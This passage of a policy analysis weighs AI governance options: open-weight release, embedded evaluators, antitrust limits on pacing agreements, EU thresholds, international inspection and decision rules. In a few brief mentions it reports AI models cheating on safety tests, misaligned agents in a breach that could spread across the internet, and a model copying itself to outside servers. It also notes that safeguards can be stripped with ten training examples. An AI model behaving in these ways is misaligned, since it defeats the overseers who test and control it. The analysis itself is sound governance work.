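She doubts that the approach would work for loss of control, since people have long experience of new tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful. It argues that if the leading companies had aligned their models, those models would have about six months to help people prepare before open models became equally capable. But it also says that nobody yet knows how to align AI, and without alignment the six months offer much less protection.

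Toner herself warns that the buffer may be too short. For example, someone may discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, no matter how long developers had withheld their newest weights.

### Irreversibility and option value

When nobody knows whether a release is dangerous, waiting can be valuable because people may find out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, makes this argument about developing natural areas. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't undo the flooding. If it might learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, it should count the loss of that choice against building now. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

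Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Over two years, society gains 10 for each year that the weights are available. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a loss of 100. By the end of the first year, the developer will know whether the model is dangerous.

- Publish now: 10 + 10 − (20% × 100) = 0
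- Wait, then publish only if the model is safe: 80% × 10 = 8

Waiting a year is worth 8 more than publishing at the start, even though it gives up the first year's benefit. The whole advantage comes from what the developer learns during that year. If it learned nothing, publishing after the year would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so it would do better never to publish. Never publishing is worth 0, the same as publishing at the start.

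Waiting for test results may not be worthwhile if the tests are imperfect. Suppose the developer's tests never flag a safe model as dangerous but miss half of the dangerous ones. Publishing whenever the tests find nothing would be worth (80% × 10) + (10% × −90) = −1, so waiting for the results would gain nothing. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than about 56% of dangerous models. An argument for delay should therefore explain what people will learn during it.

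So far the example assumes that the developer or government can always end the restriction. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that it becomes permanent, in which case society loses 20 because a few companies keep control of the technology.

- Wait, with a risk of permanent restriction: (70% × 8) − (30% × 20) = 5.6 − 6 = −0.4

Publishing now, still worth 0, is slightly better. The two choices have equal value when the chance of permanence is about 29%. Either choice may be impossible to undo, so we can't decide whether to publish based on irreversibility alone.

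Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, names three ways a course of events becomes hard to reverse: one company dominates a market, people depend on infrastructure that is hard to replace, or institutions settle into a routine. A restriction on open weights could lead to all three. Developers of closed models would gain customers and money for lobbying, those customers would build software around hosted models, and the agency that issued licences would have staff whose jobs depended on licensing.

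Recent rules have been easier to change than this suggests. The US government lifted the June order within three weeks, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI after 15 months. Kolt and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, but the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems before they took effect. But these cases show only that governments can change rules. If a restriction drove the developers of open models out of business, repealing it wouldn't bring them back. No one has good evidence for the 30% in the example, or for a much lower figure.

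A developer can also host the model for people to use while it waits to publish the weights. Suppose hosting it for the first year gives society a benefit of 6 and allows the developer to stop any serious misuse. Waiting is then worth 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, which is better than publishing now, even with the risk of permanent restriction. Moonshot did something similar when it hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for two weeks before publishing the weights, but that is a short time to discover a rare danger.

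Governments could instead allow open release until something goes wrong. Astral Codex Ten recommends saving political effort for dangers where acting after the first harm would be too late, such as an AI takeover. It expects hacking and biological attacks to get worse gradually enough for governments to react, but concedes that biological attacks are so rare that AI might become far more dangerous between attempts.

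The reaction would still come too late for weights already in circulation. The blog also predicts that the government will panic and ban open weights altogether. A ban passed in a panic could easily remain in force after the reason for it is gone, so people who fear permanent restriction also have reason to worry about releasing a model too early.

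## Measures that need incompatible institutions

Some safety measures conflict even when a government has time to prepare both. Two measures are institutionally incompatible when each needs a body whose powers, secrecy or membership rules defeat the other. For example, a company protects a model's files best by giving almost nobody access to them, but an audit is of little use unless outsiders can inspect the company. More money wouldn't resolve the conflict, because each body makes the other's job harder by doing its own well. In practice, each side usually has to give up part of what it wants.

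### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

To protect weights from theft, a developer restricts who can access them and keeps the details of its defences secret. Every auditor it admits is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe. But if auditors see only the documents the developer has prepared for them, it can hide its mistakes.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a closer form of inspection. Each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. An evaluator who followed the training might notice a model learning to cheat on safety tests, even if its final scores looked good. Anthropic committed to this in September without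 waiting for its rivals. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. Supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff and read confidential records without publishing them, so outsiders can scrutinize a company without making its secrets public. But bank supervisors work for a public agency that can order the bank to change its conduct. A company that invites its own evaluators can decide how much they see and whether to renew their contract.

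Evaluators had published reports on progress inside Anthropic by the end of November, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That fee, $200 million a year, gives Accenture a strong reason to please Anthropic.

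The same article questions the independence of METR, a research organisation that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The article is an opinion piece against Amodei's plan, and these ties don't show that METR has softened any finding. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach concerned OpenAI's agents, so it is weak evidence of how METR would treat Anthropic. A regulator could remove the financial tie by choosing and paying the evaluators, but it would need staff who could judge their work.

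In legislative proposals published in November, Amodei tries to reconcile secrecy with scrutiny by giving different people different information. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to the plan, companies would have to disclose serious incidents to the public but could limit the most sensitive material to evaluators or regulators. Testers would also try to get past the protections around the weights, so some of the scrutiny would improve security.

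*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests a similar division for emergency plans. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry for particular emergencies, such as a model copying itself to outside servers. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it had set aside. Anyone could read the list of emergencies, but access to the plans might be limited to the registry and the organisations involved. The registry could then discover, for instance, that a developer was relying on a cloud company to shut down servers when that company had not promised to. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

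Under either scheme, the public has to trust the people who have seen the secret part. That is easier if they come from several organisations and the company can't dismiss them.

### Coordination and competition law

Embedded evaluators are the first step in Amodei's plan to slow AI development. He wants to slow down because AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face breach showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

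A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei's second step is therefore for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The companies would need a forum where they can discuss their plans and hold one another to a common pace, but competition authorities exist partly to prevent such forums.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law gives joint research only partial protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already argued that fear of antitrust suits might deter companies even from useful cooperation, such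 as testing models together or sharing information about dangers. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause in mid-2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competition law might prevent it.

The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the slowdown. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions. The last column of the table shows whether each version involves an agreement between rivals, which is the central question under the Sherman Act.

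| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low if each company decides alone |
| Collective | Developers agree to pause under certain conditions | High |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all agree to pause if any model fails | High, since the companies still make an agreement |
| Legal requirement | The law requires tests, and a pause if they find dangerous abilities | Low, since no agreement is necessary |

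Embedded evaluators could add to the risk. If one team works inside two rival companies, it may pass each company's plans to the other, and a court might see the team as the means by which the companies reached an agreement.

The replies to Amodei's essay soon became evidence in a lawsuit. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and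 Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public support for the same idea doesn't prove that the companies made a deal. Musk, for one, thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

As a compromise, an article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should promise to judge cooperation on good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Other agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that a court won't consider whether they did any good.

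That would help with joint tests but perhaps not with a joint slowdown. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defence that competition is itself harmful. Companies would defend a joint slowdown with much the same argument, so they would probably need an exemption from Congress.

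*Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, from PYMNTS, reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was already winning the race it proposed to slow.

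A slowdown protects the leader if every developer has to wait, because a rival with a faster method can't use that method to overtake. If only developers of the most advanced models have to wait, everyone behind them can catch up. A waiver that let the leading companies write the limits would let them choose who has to wait, and they have the most to gain from that choice.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation that could replace an agreement between companies with a rule Congress imposes on all of them. The proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI's recent releases have been about 52 days apart, so a 90-day wait could slow research noticeably, although it would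 limit only how companies use a model internally, not when they sell it.

This would largely remove the conflict with competition law, but Congress would have to act. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has mostly stalled. It may move again when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

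Until then, a company can safely slow down only by deciding to do so on its own. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. But it also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI has kept releasing advanced models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies say they mean to slow their work, not stop it.

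### Licensing and open development

A licence works only if a regulator knows whom to hold responsible. For a hosted model, this is the company that trained it, runs it and can correct it. But with an open model, one company may train it, a stranger may remove its refusals, someone else may compress it to fit on a laptop, and a business may build a product on the result. Open development depends on letting people modify and build on models without asking permission.

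The EU's AI Act borrows much of its structure from product-safety law, under which manufacturers check products before selling them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that governments keep fitting AI into older categories such as products, infrastructure or online platforms, and that the resulting rules conflict. The product category fits open models poorly because users can modify a model and pass copies to thousands of people, which buyers of ordinary products rarely do.

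The Act uses the amount of computation in training as a rough guide to a model's power. Gomes explains that European guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations). Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, which brings stricter duties, though the developer can contest the presumption.

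Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. The strongest open models therefore have an identifiable provider under the Act, the original developer. That developer can test the model before release but can't monitor or repair other people's copies afterwards.

Small modifications are harder to deal with. Someone who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and the guidelines generally set that threshold at a third of the computing used for the original. But Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

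These quantities are far apart. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and someone then retrains it on ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times.

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- A third of that: about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
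- Removing the safeguards: 6 × 70 billion × 25,000 ≈ 10¹⁶ operations

The dangerous change uses about 200 million times less compute than a change that would make its author a provider. The original model also falls below the threshold for systemic risk.

The EU can't solve this by lowering the threshold, because the rule would then also cover a hospital that adapts a model to its clinical notes. A rule against removing safeguards would be better targeted, but officials would have to find and test the altered copies, and many of the people who upload them are anonymous.

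Europe has also tried to tie liability to commercial activity. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and a business that supplies defective software can be liable even without proof that it was careless. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer can therefore publish an experimental model without risking a claim, while a company that sells it to hospitals could be liable for its defects. This is a reasonable way to protect open development, and it gives businesses a reason to choose safer models. It has little effect on someone who removes a model's safeguards and gives it away, or on a criminal who downloads it.

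### National control and international access

Under export-style control, such as the June order against Anthropic, one government decides who may have a model and doesn't have to publish its evidence. It can therefore act quickly and protect intelligence sources. A body meant to give many countries access to AI instead needs members from rival blocs and rules that apply to all of them, and it must give any country it excludes reasons that the country can contest.

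Gomes proposes a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 and inspects nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened the agency through a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and those with them agreed to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI might offer computing power and models to countries that accept inspection.

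The agency would check how much computing power a developer used for training, the type and size of the model, whether it had passed safety tests, and any limits on its use. Most checks would rely on automatic records from the chips, the hardware guarantees that Gomes favours. Inspectors would look more closely if computing patterns didn't match what a developer had declared, if a report was missing, or if someone made a credible complaint. A developer that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem. If violations continued, it could lose its certification, and serious violations could lead member states to impose export controls.

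The nuclear comparison fails in several ways, some of which Gomes acknowledges. IAEA inspectors rely on accounting for material. If a plant should have 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and has only 95, they know that some is missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so this kind of accounting would not reveal the theft. AI also changes much faster than reactors do. If an agency took two years to agree on how much computing power is dangerous, developers might by then need far less to reach the same ability.

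Gomes compares weights to encryption software, whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. He concludes that an agency should watch chips, which are physical objects that relatively few companies can make. Watching chips is a better way to inspect large training runs, but nobody has yet shown how to verify a developer's total computing on that scale without exposing its secrets.

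Enforcement would also depend on national governments. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but has no army and imposes no export controls of its own. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each veto a Security Council resolution. An AI agency with the same structure could probably discipline small countries much more easily than the United States or China.

Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, but he also wants strict limits on exports of AI chips, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out. Export limits might give China a reason to bargain, but they might also persuade it that an inspection agency is another way to keep it behind, and that it should keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

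The United States has tried a limited compromise in its export law. Since 2007 the government has been able to let approved customers abroad, initially in China, receive certain sensitive goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the customers accept monitoring and agree to limits on how they use the goods. A rule of January 2025 would have extended this to data centres, with caps on computing power for each country, but the government withdrew it four months later. The arrangement gives access in exchange for inspection, as an international agency would, but one country sets the terms and can cancel them. Gomes suggests that regional organisations such as the African Union should do some of the checking and settle disputes, so that poorer countries aren't only the ones being inspected.

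### Open weights without public computing

Institutions can also fail because a government creates only some of the ones it needs. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, the computer scientist Lovén (2026) argues this about attempts to spread control over AI through open weights, computing on local devices, publicly run computing centres, and national systems that include everything from chips to models. He thinks each is necessary, but that a partial combination can be worse than none.

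If a government supports open weights without public computing, anyone is allowed to inspect a model, but only organisations with enough chips can do so. If it builds public computing centres that offer only closed models, whoever runs the centre decides who gets access instead of the previous gatekeeper. If only one of these policies is in place, the companies and officials affected will also adapt to it. For example, a cloud company might praise open weights while raising the price of the servers needed to run them.

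These examples show that half a reform can disappoint, but not yet why it would be worse than no reform. Without open weights, the owners of large computing clusters would still be the only ones able to inspect many models. Open weights alone did help Hugging Face investigate its breach.

Passing half of a reform could do net harm by making the other half less likely. As an invented example, suppose that open weights and public computing together are worth 10, open weights alone are worth 2, and having neither is worth 0. If the government waits, it has a 50% chance of passing both later and a 50% chance of passing neither. If it supports open weights now, legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, and the chance of adding public computing falls to 10%.

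- Wait for both: 50% × 10 = 5
- Support open weights now: (10% × 10) + (90% × 2) = 2.8

Waiting is better here even though open weights alone are better than nothing. Waiting becomes worse if the chance of adding public computing stays above 37.5%, so the argument depends on a political prediction.

Lovén's article is an opinion piece and he doesn't test the claim, so it warrants the same caution as the theory of second best. He proposes a benchmark in which adversaries try to exploit pairs of reforms, which could at least show whether particular combinations are easy to defeat. He also describes ways to avoid the problem. For example, a public computing centre's founding rules could require it to offer open models, so that the government couldn't fund the centre without them.

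### The White House accord and statutory audits

Governments can also either persuade companies to accept outside auditors or compel them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

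Amodei had asked for more in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His company had supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be more open about safety, but he no longer thought openness was enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

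| | White House accord | Statutory audits with power to block |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody, though six companies have promised to | Every developer the law covers |
| If a company refuses | Bad publicity | The agency can block its model |
| When it can start | As soon as companies appoint auditors | After Congress passes a law and an agency hires staff |
| How it can end | A company or president abandons it | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
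| Small and open developers | No new duties unless they sign | Costs may exclude them unless the law exempts or subsidises them |

The accord's main advantage is speed. It also creates no agency with the power to silence a developer, so people who fear concentrated power have less reason to object. But a company is most likely to leave when an audit threatens an important release, which is when the audit matters most. The signatories also can't use the accord to agree on pace without legal risk. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that federal officials' approval didn't excuse a scheme by oil companies to raise prices, because Congress hadn't authorised it.

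A statute gives auditors more power without guaranteeing that they will use it well. Homeland Security News Wire cites Boeing's 737 Max as a failure of self-regulation, because the company hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. The FAA had certified the aircraft, relying partly on checks by Boeing's own employees. An AI agency would also be tempted to rely on company employees, since few people outside the leading companies understand the newest models. It would need its own experts and direct access to the evidence to use its power to block a model effectively.

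The accord could help train those experts if its auditors later worked for the agency or showed it which tests were useful. But the accord could also make the problem look solved, which would give Congress a reason to do nothing.

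## Methods for choosing between conflicting measures

When two safety measures conflict and no redesign satisfies both aims, a government has to choose one or compromise. Analysts have several methods for making that choice, which can lead to different policies even when applied to the same facts.

Suppose a government is deciding what a developer may do with the weights of a powerful new model. Restriction keeps the weights on the developer's servers, open release lets anyone download them, and staged release gives them to vetted users first and possibly to the public later. The government considers three possible futures. The table shows the loss to society from each option in each future, in invented units.

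| Policy | Severe misuse of open models | Abuse of concentrated power | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 20 | 90 | 15 |
| Open | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Staged | 45 | 55 | 10 |

Restricting weights prevents only some of the misuse, because attackers can turn to other open models, and releasing them prevents only some of the abuse of power, because a few companies still own most of the computing power. The losses in the last column are ordinary benefits that people miss out on while they can't have the weights.

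### Marginal-risk analysis

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
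3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

These steps assess one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor and colleagues tried them on two kinds and reached opposite answers. For fake sexual images, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, and recommended acting against versions adapted for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

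In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. GLM-5.3 can now build complete exploits on its own, so an analyst would have to repeat the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues had also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. Hugging Face's staff lacked that advantage in July 2026, when hosted models refused to help them. Because the sixth step had put the assumption in writing, an analyst can easily see which part of the analysis to revise.

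Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those studies couldn't show by themselves that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong. In a summary, Stanford HAI, a university research institute, criticises an MIT study for not comparing open models with closed ones or with a web search. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

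Even a complete marginal-risk analysis covers only part of the decision. If severe misuse and abuse of power each have a 10% chance of happening, choosing open release over restriction adds 8 to the expected loss from misuse (10% of the difference between 100 and 20). But it also lowers the expected loss by 6 in the future where someone abuses power and by 12 in the future where neither harm happens. The analysis would include the increase of 8 but omit the total reduction of 18. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

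The most serious objection, which OpenAI's researchers raised when they tested gpt-oss, is that small increases in risk add up. The total is easy to miss when each release is compared only with the models already available. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1% before modern AI and each of eight releases adds half a percentage point, every release looks minor by that comparison, but together they raise the chance to 5%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state it clearly.

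Competition makes this problem worse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (October 2025) that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Under some of these policies, a company could weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues note that this would seem strange in aviation, where no airline could expect a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

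The companies reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely be sure how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same will harm more people, even though the first was already available.

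Comparing a model with existing models shows whether withholding it would make much difference, while comparing it with the time before AI shows whether the total risk has become too high. If the total risk is too high but each release adds little to it, a single developer can't solve the problem by holding back, and a government needs either a rule for all developers or better defences.

In the framework from Zhipu and Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter checks for those well below it. A related weakness is that, as the frontier advances, a model with the same dangerous abilities would qualify for lighter checks a year later. The framework's fixed red lines and periodic review of cumulative risk are meant to address this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise advises companies and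 regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis measures all the good and bad effects of a policy in one unit, multiplies each by its probability and adds them up. The break-even formula for two risks is a simple version. In the example, the best policy is the one with the lowest expected loss. If misuse and abuse of power each have a 10% chance, the expected loss from restriction is (10% × 20) + (10% × 90) + (80% × 15) = 23. The table repeats the calculation for each policy and for a higher chance of misuse.

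| Chance of misuse, abused power, neither | Restrict | Open | Staged | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 23 | 13 | 18 | Open |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 24 | 33 | 25 | Restrict |

To find where the answer changes, keep the chance of abused power at 10% and call the chance of misuse *p*. The expected losses are then:

- Restrict: 22.5 + 5*p*
- Staged: 14.5 + 35*p*
- Open: 3 + 100*p*

Open release is best when the chance of misuse, *p*, is below about 18%, staged release when it is between about 18% and 27%, and restriction when it is higher. Two experts who estimate *p* at 20% and 25% would both recommend staged release, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If they estimated 15% and 30%, the first would recommend open release and the second would recommend restriction.

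Small changes in the losses can matter as much. With a 30% chance of misuse, restriction beats staged release by only one unit. If the loss from abuse of power under restriction were more than 100 instead of 90, staged release would be the better choice. Nobody can measure the harm of abused power accurately enough to tell 90 from 100.

The hardest task is choosing the unit of comparison. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that few regulators seem to have used systematic cost-benefit analysis to decide how much risk to accept. Shipping regulators are an exception. They took aviation as a model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They calculated aviation's benefit, measured by company revenue, for each expected death and applied the same ratio to ships.

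Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work as a measure of AI's benefits, since it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. It would work especially badly for open weights, because a developer that gives a model away may earn almost nothing from it, however much hospitals and universities gain. A measure based on revenue would therefore favour closed models.

A single table also represents the government as deciding only once. To include option value, the analyst has to add the decisions the government could make later and what it might learn before making them.

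### Rules that don't use probabilities

If nobody trusts the probabilities, a government can use a rule that doesn't require them, such as choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 90 for restriction, 100 for open release and 55 for staged release, so this rule selects staged release.

Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. It selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss any available policy would have had in the same future. If severe misuse happens, restriction has the smallest loss, 20, so open release, with a loss of 100, has a regret of 80.

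| Policy | Regret if misuse happens | Regret if power is abused | Regret if neither | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0 | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Open | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged | 25 | 25 | 10 | 25 |

Staged release wins again because of the losses assumed for it, not because it is a compromise. A policy exactly halfway between the other two would lose 60 in each bad future, whereas staged release loses only 45 and 55. Those lower losses depend on vetting working. If a vetted user leaked the weights, as happened with LLaMA, the loss from misuse might be 95 instead of 45. Restriction would then have both the smallest worst loss, at 90 against 95 for staged release, and the smallest maximum regret, at 60 against 75.

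Ignoring probabilities can also lead to choosing the option with the higher expected loss. Both rules would still select staged release if the chance of severe misuse were one in a million. With a 10% chance of abuse of power, the expected loss would then be about 14.5 from staged release, compared with 3 from open release.

Another oddity of regret is that adding a bad option can reorder the others. Suppose a new option would force every developer to publish everything, including its training methods, and would lose 200 if misuse happened but nothing otherwise. Nobody would choose it. Yet because it would prevent all the harm from abused power, adding it raises restriction's largest regret from 60 to 90, while open release's stays at 80. Open release now ranks above restriction, although the outcomes of both are unchanged. Staged release still comes first here, but in another case the winner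 could change too.

Under the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law, governments should also act before they know the probabilities. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the principle obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They reason that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm would be irreversible. This is a strong argument for reducing extinction risk, but it is less helpful in the dispute over open weights, where either choice may be irreversible.

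People who disagree about open weights may therefore disagree about probabilities or about how bad each harm would be, and better evidence could settle only the disagreement about probabilities. People who accept every number in the table may still disagree because some want the lowest average loss and others want to avoid the worst case.

### Fixed risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. A regulator applies a threshold by comparing it with an estimate of the risk. If the estimate is above the limit, the company must add safeguards and try again, or stop.

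In the example, a government might reject any policy with more than a 15% chance of a loss of 80 or more. When misuse and abuse of power each have a 10% chance, all three policies pass. When the chance of misuse rises to 30%, open release fails and the other two pass. If the limit were 5%, only staged release would pass in either case. A threshold can rule out policies, but it doesn't rank those that remain.

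The answer also depends on which harms the threshold covers. If the limit applied only to misuse, restriction would always pass, however great the danger of abused power. Setting a separate limit for each harm creates a different problem, because the permitted risks add up. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same.

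Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which AI companies already use. A capability threshold might require extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. Testers can check whether a model has that capability much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack. But a capability is only a rough guide to risk, because the danger also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well others can defend themselves.

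Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then trace the ways a model could lead to harm, and finally estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Companies would test whether their models had reached that level. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want the estimates to inform decisions but not settle them automatically.

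Thresholds are useful mainly because people set them in advance. Once a company has spent heavily on a model, it has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several levels of expected harm, each with a response fixed beforehand. Tse and colleagues apply a similar scheme to open models. A model in their green zone may be released in full, one in the yellow zone needs a restricted or staged release, and one in the red zone has to wait. Many developers' own frameworks also include thresholds at which they may pause deployment or further development, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

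However, a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario among several assessors. For a biological attack, one could estimate how much a model helps with planning, another how much it helps with obtaining the pathogen, and so on. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the overall estimate.

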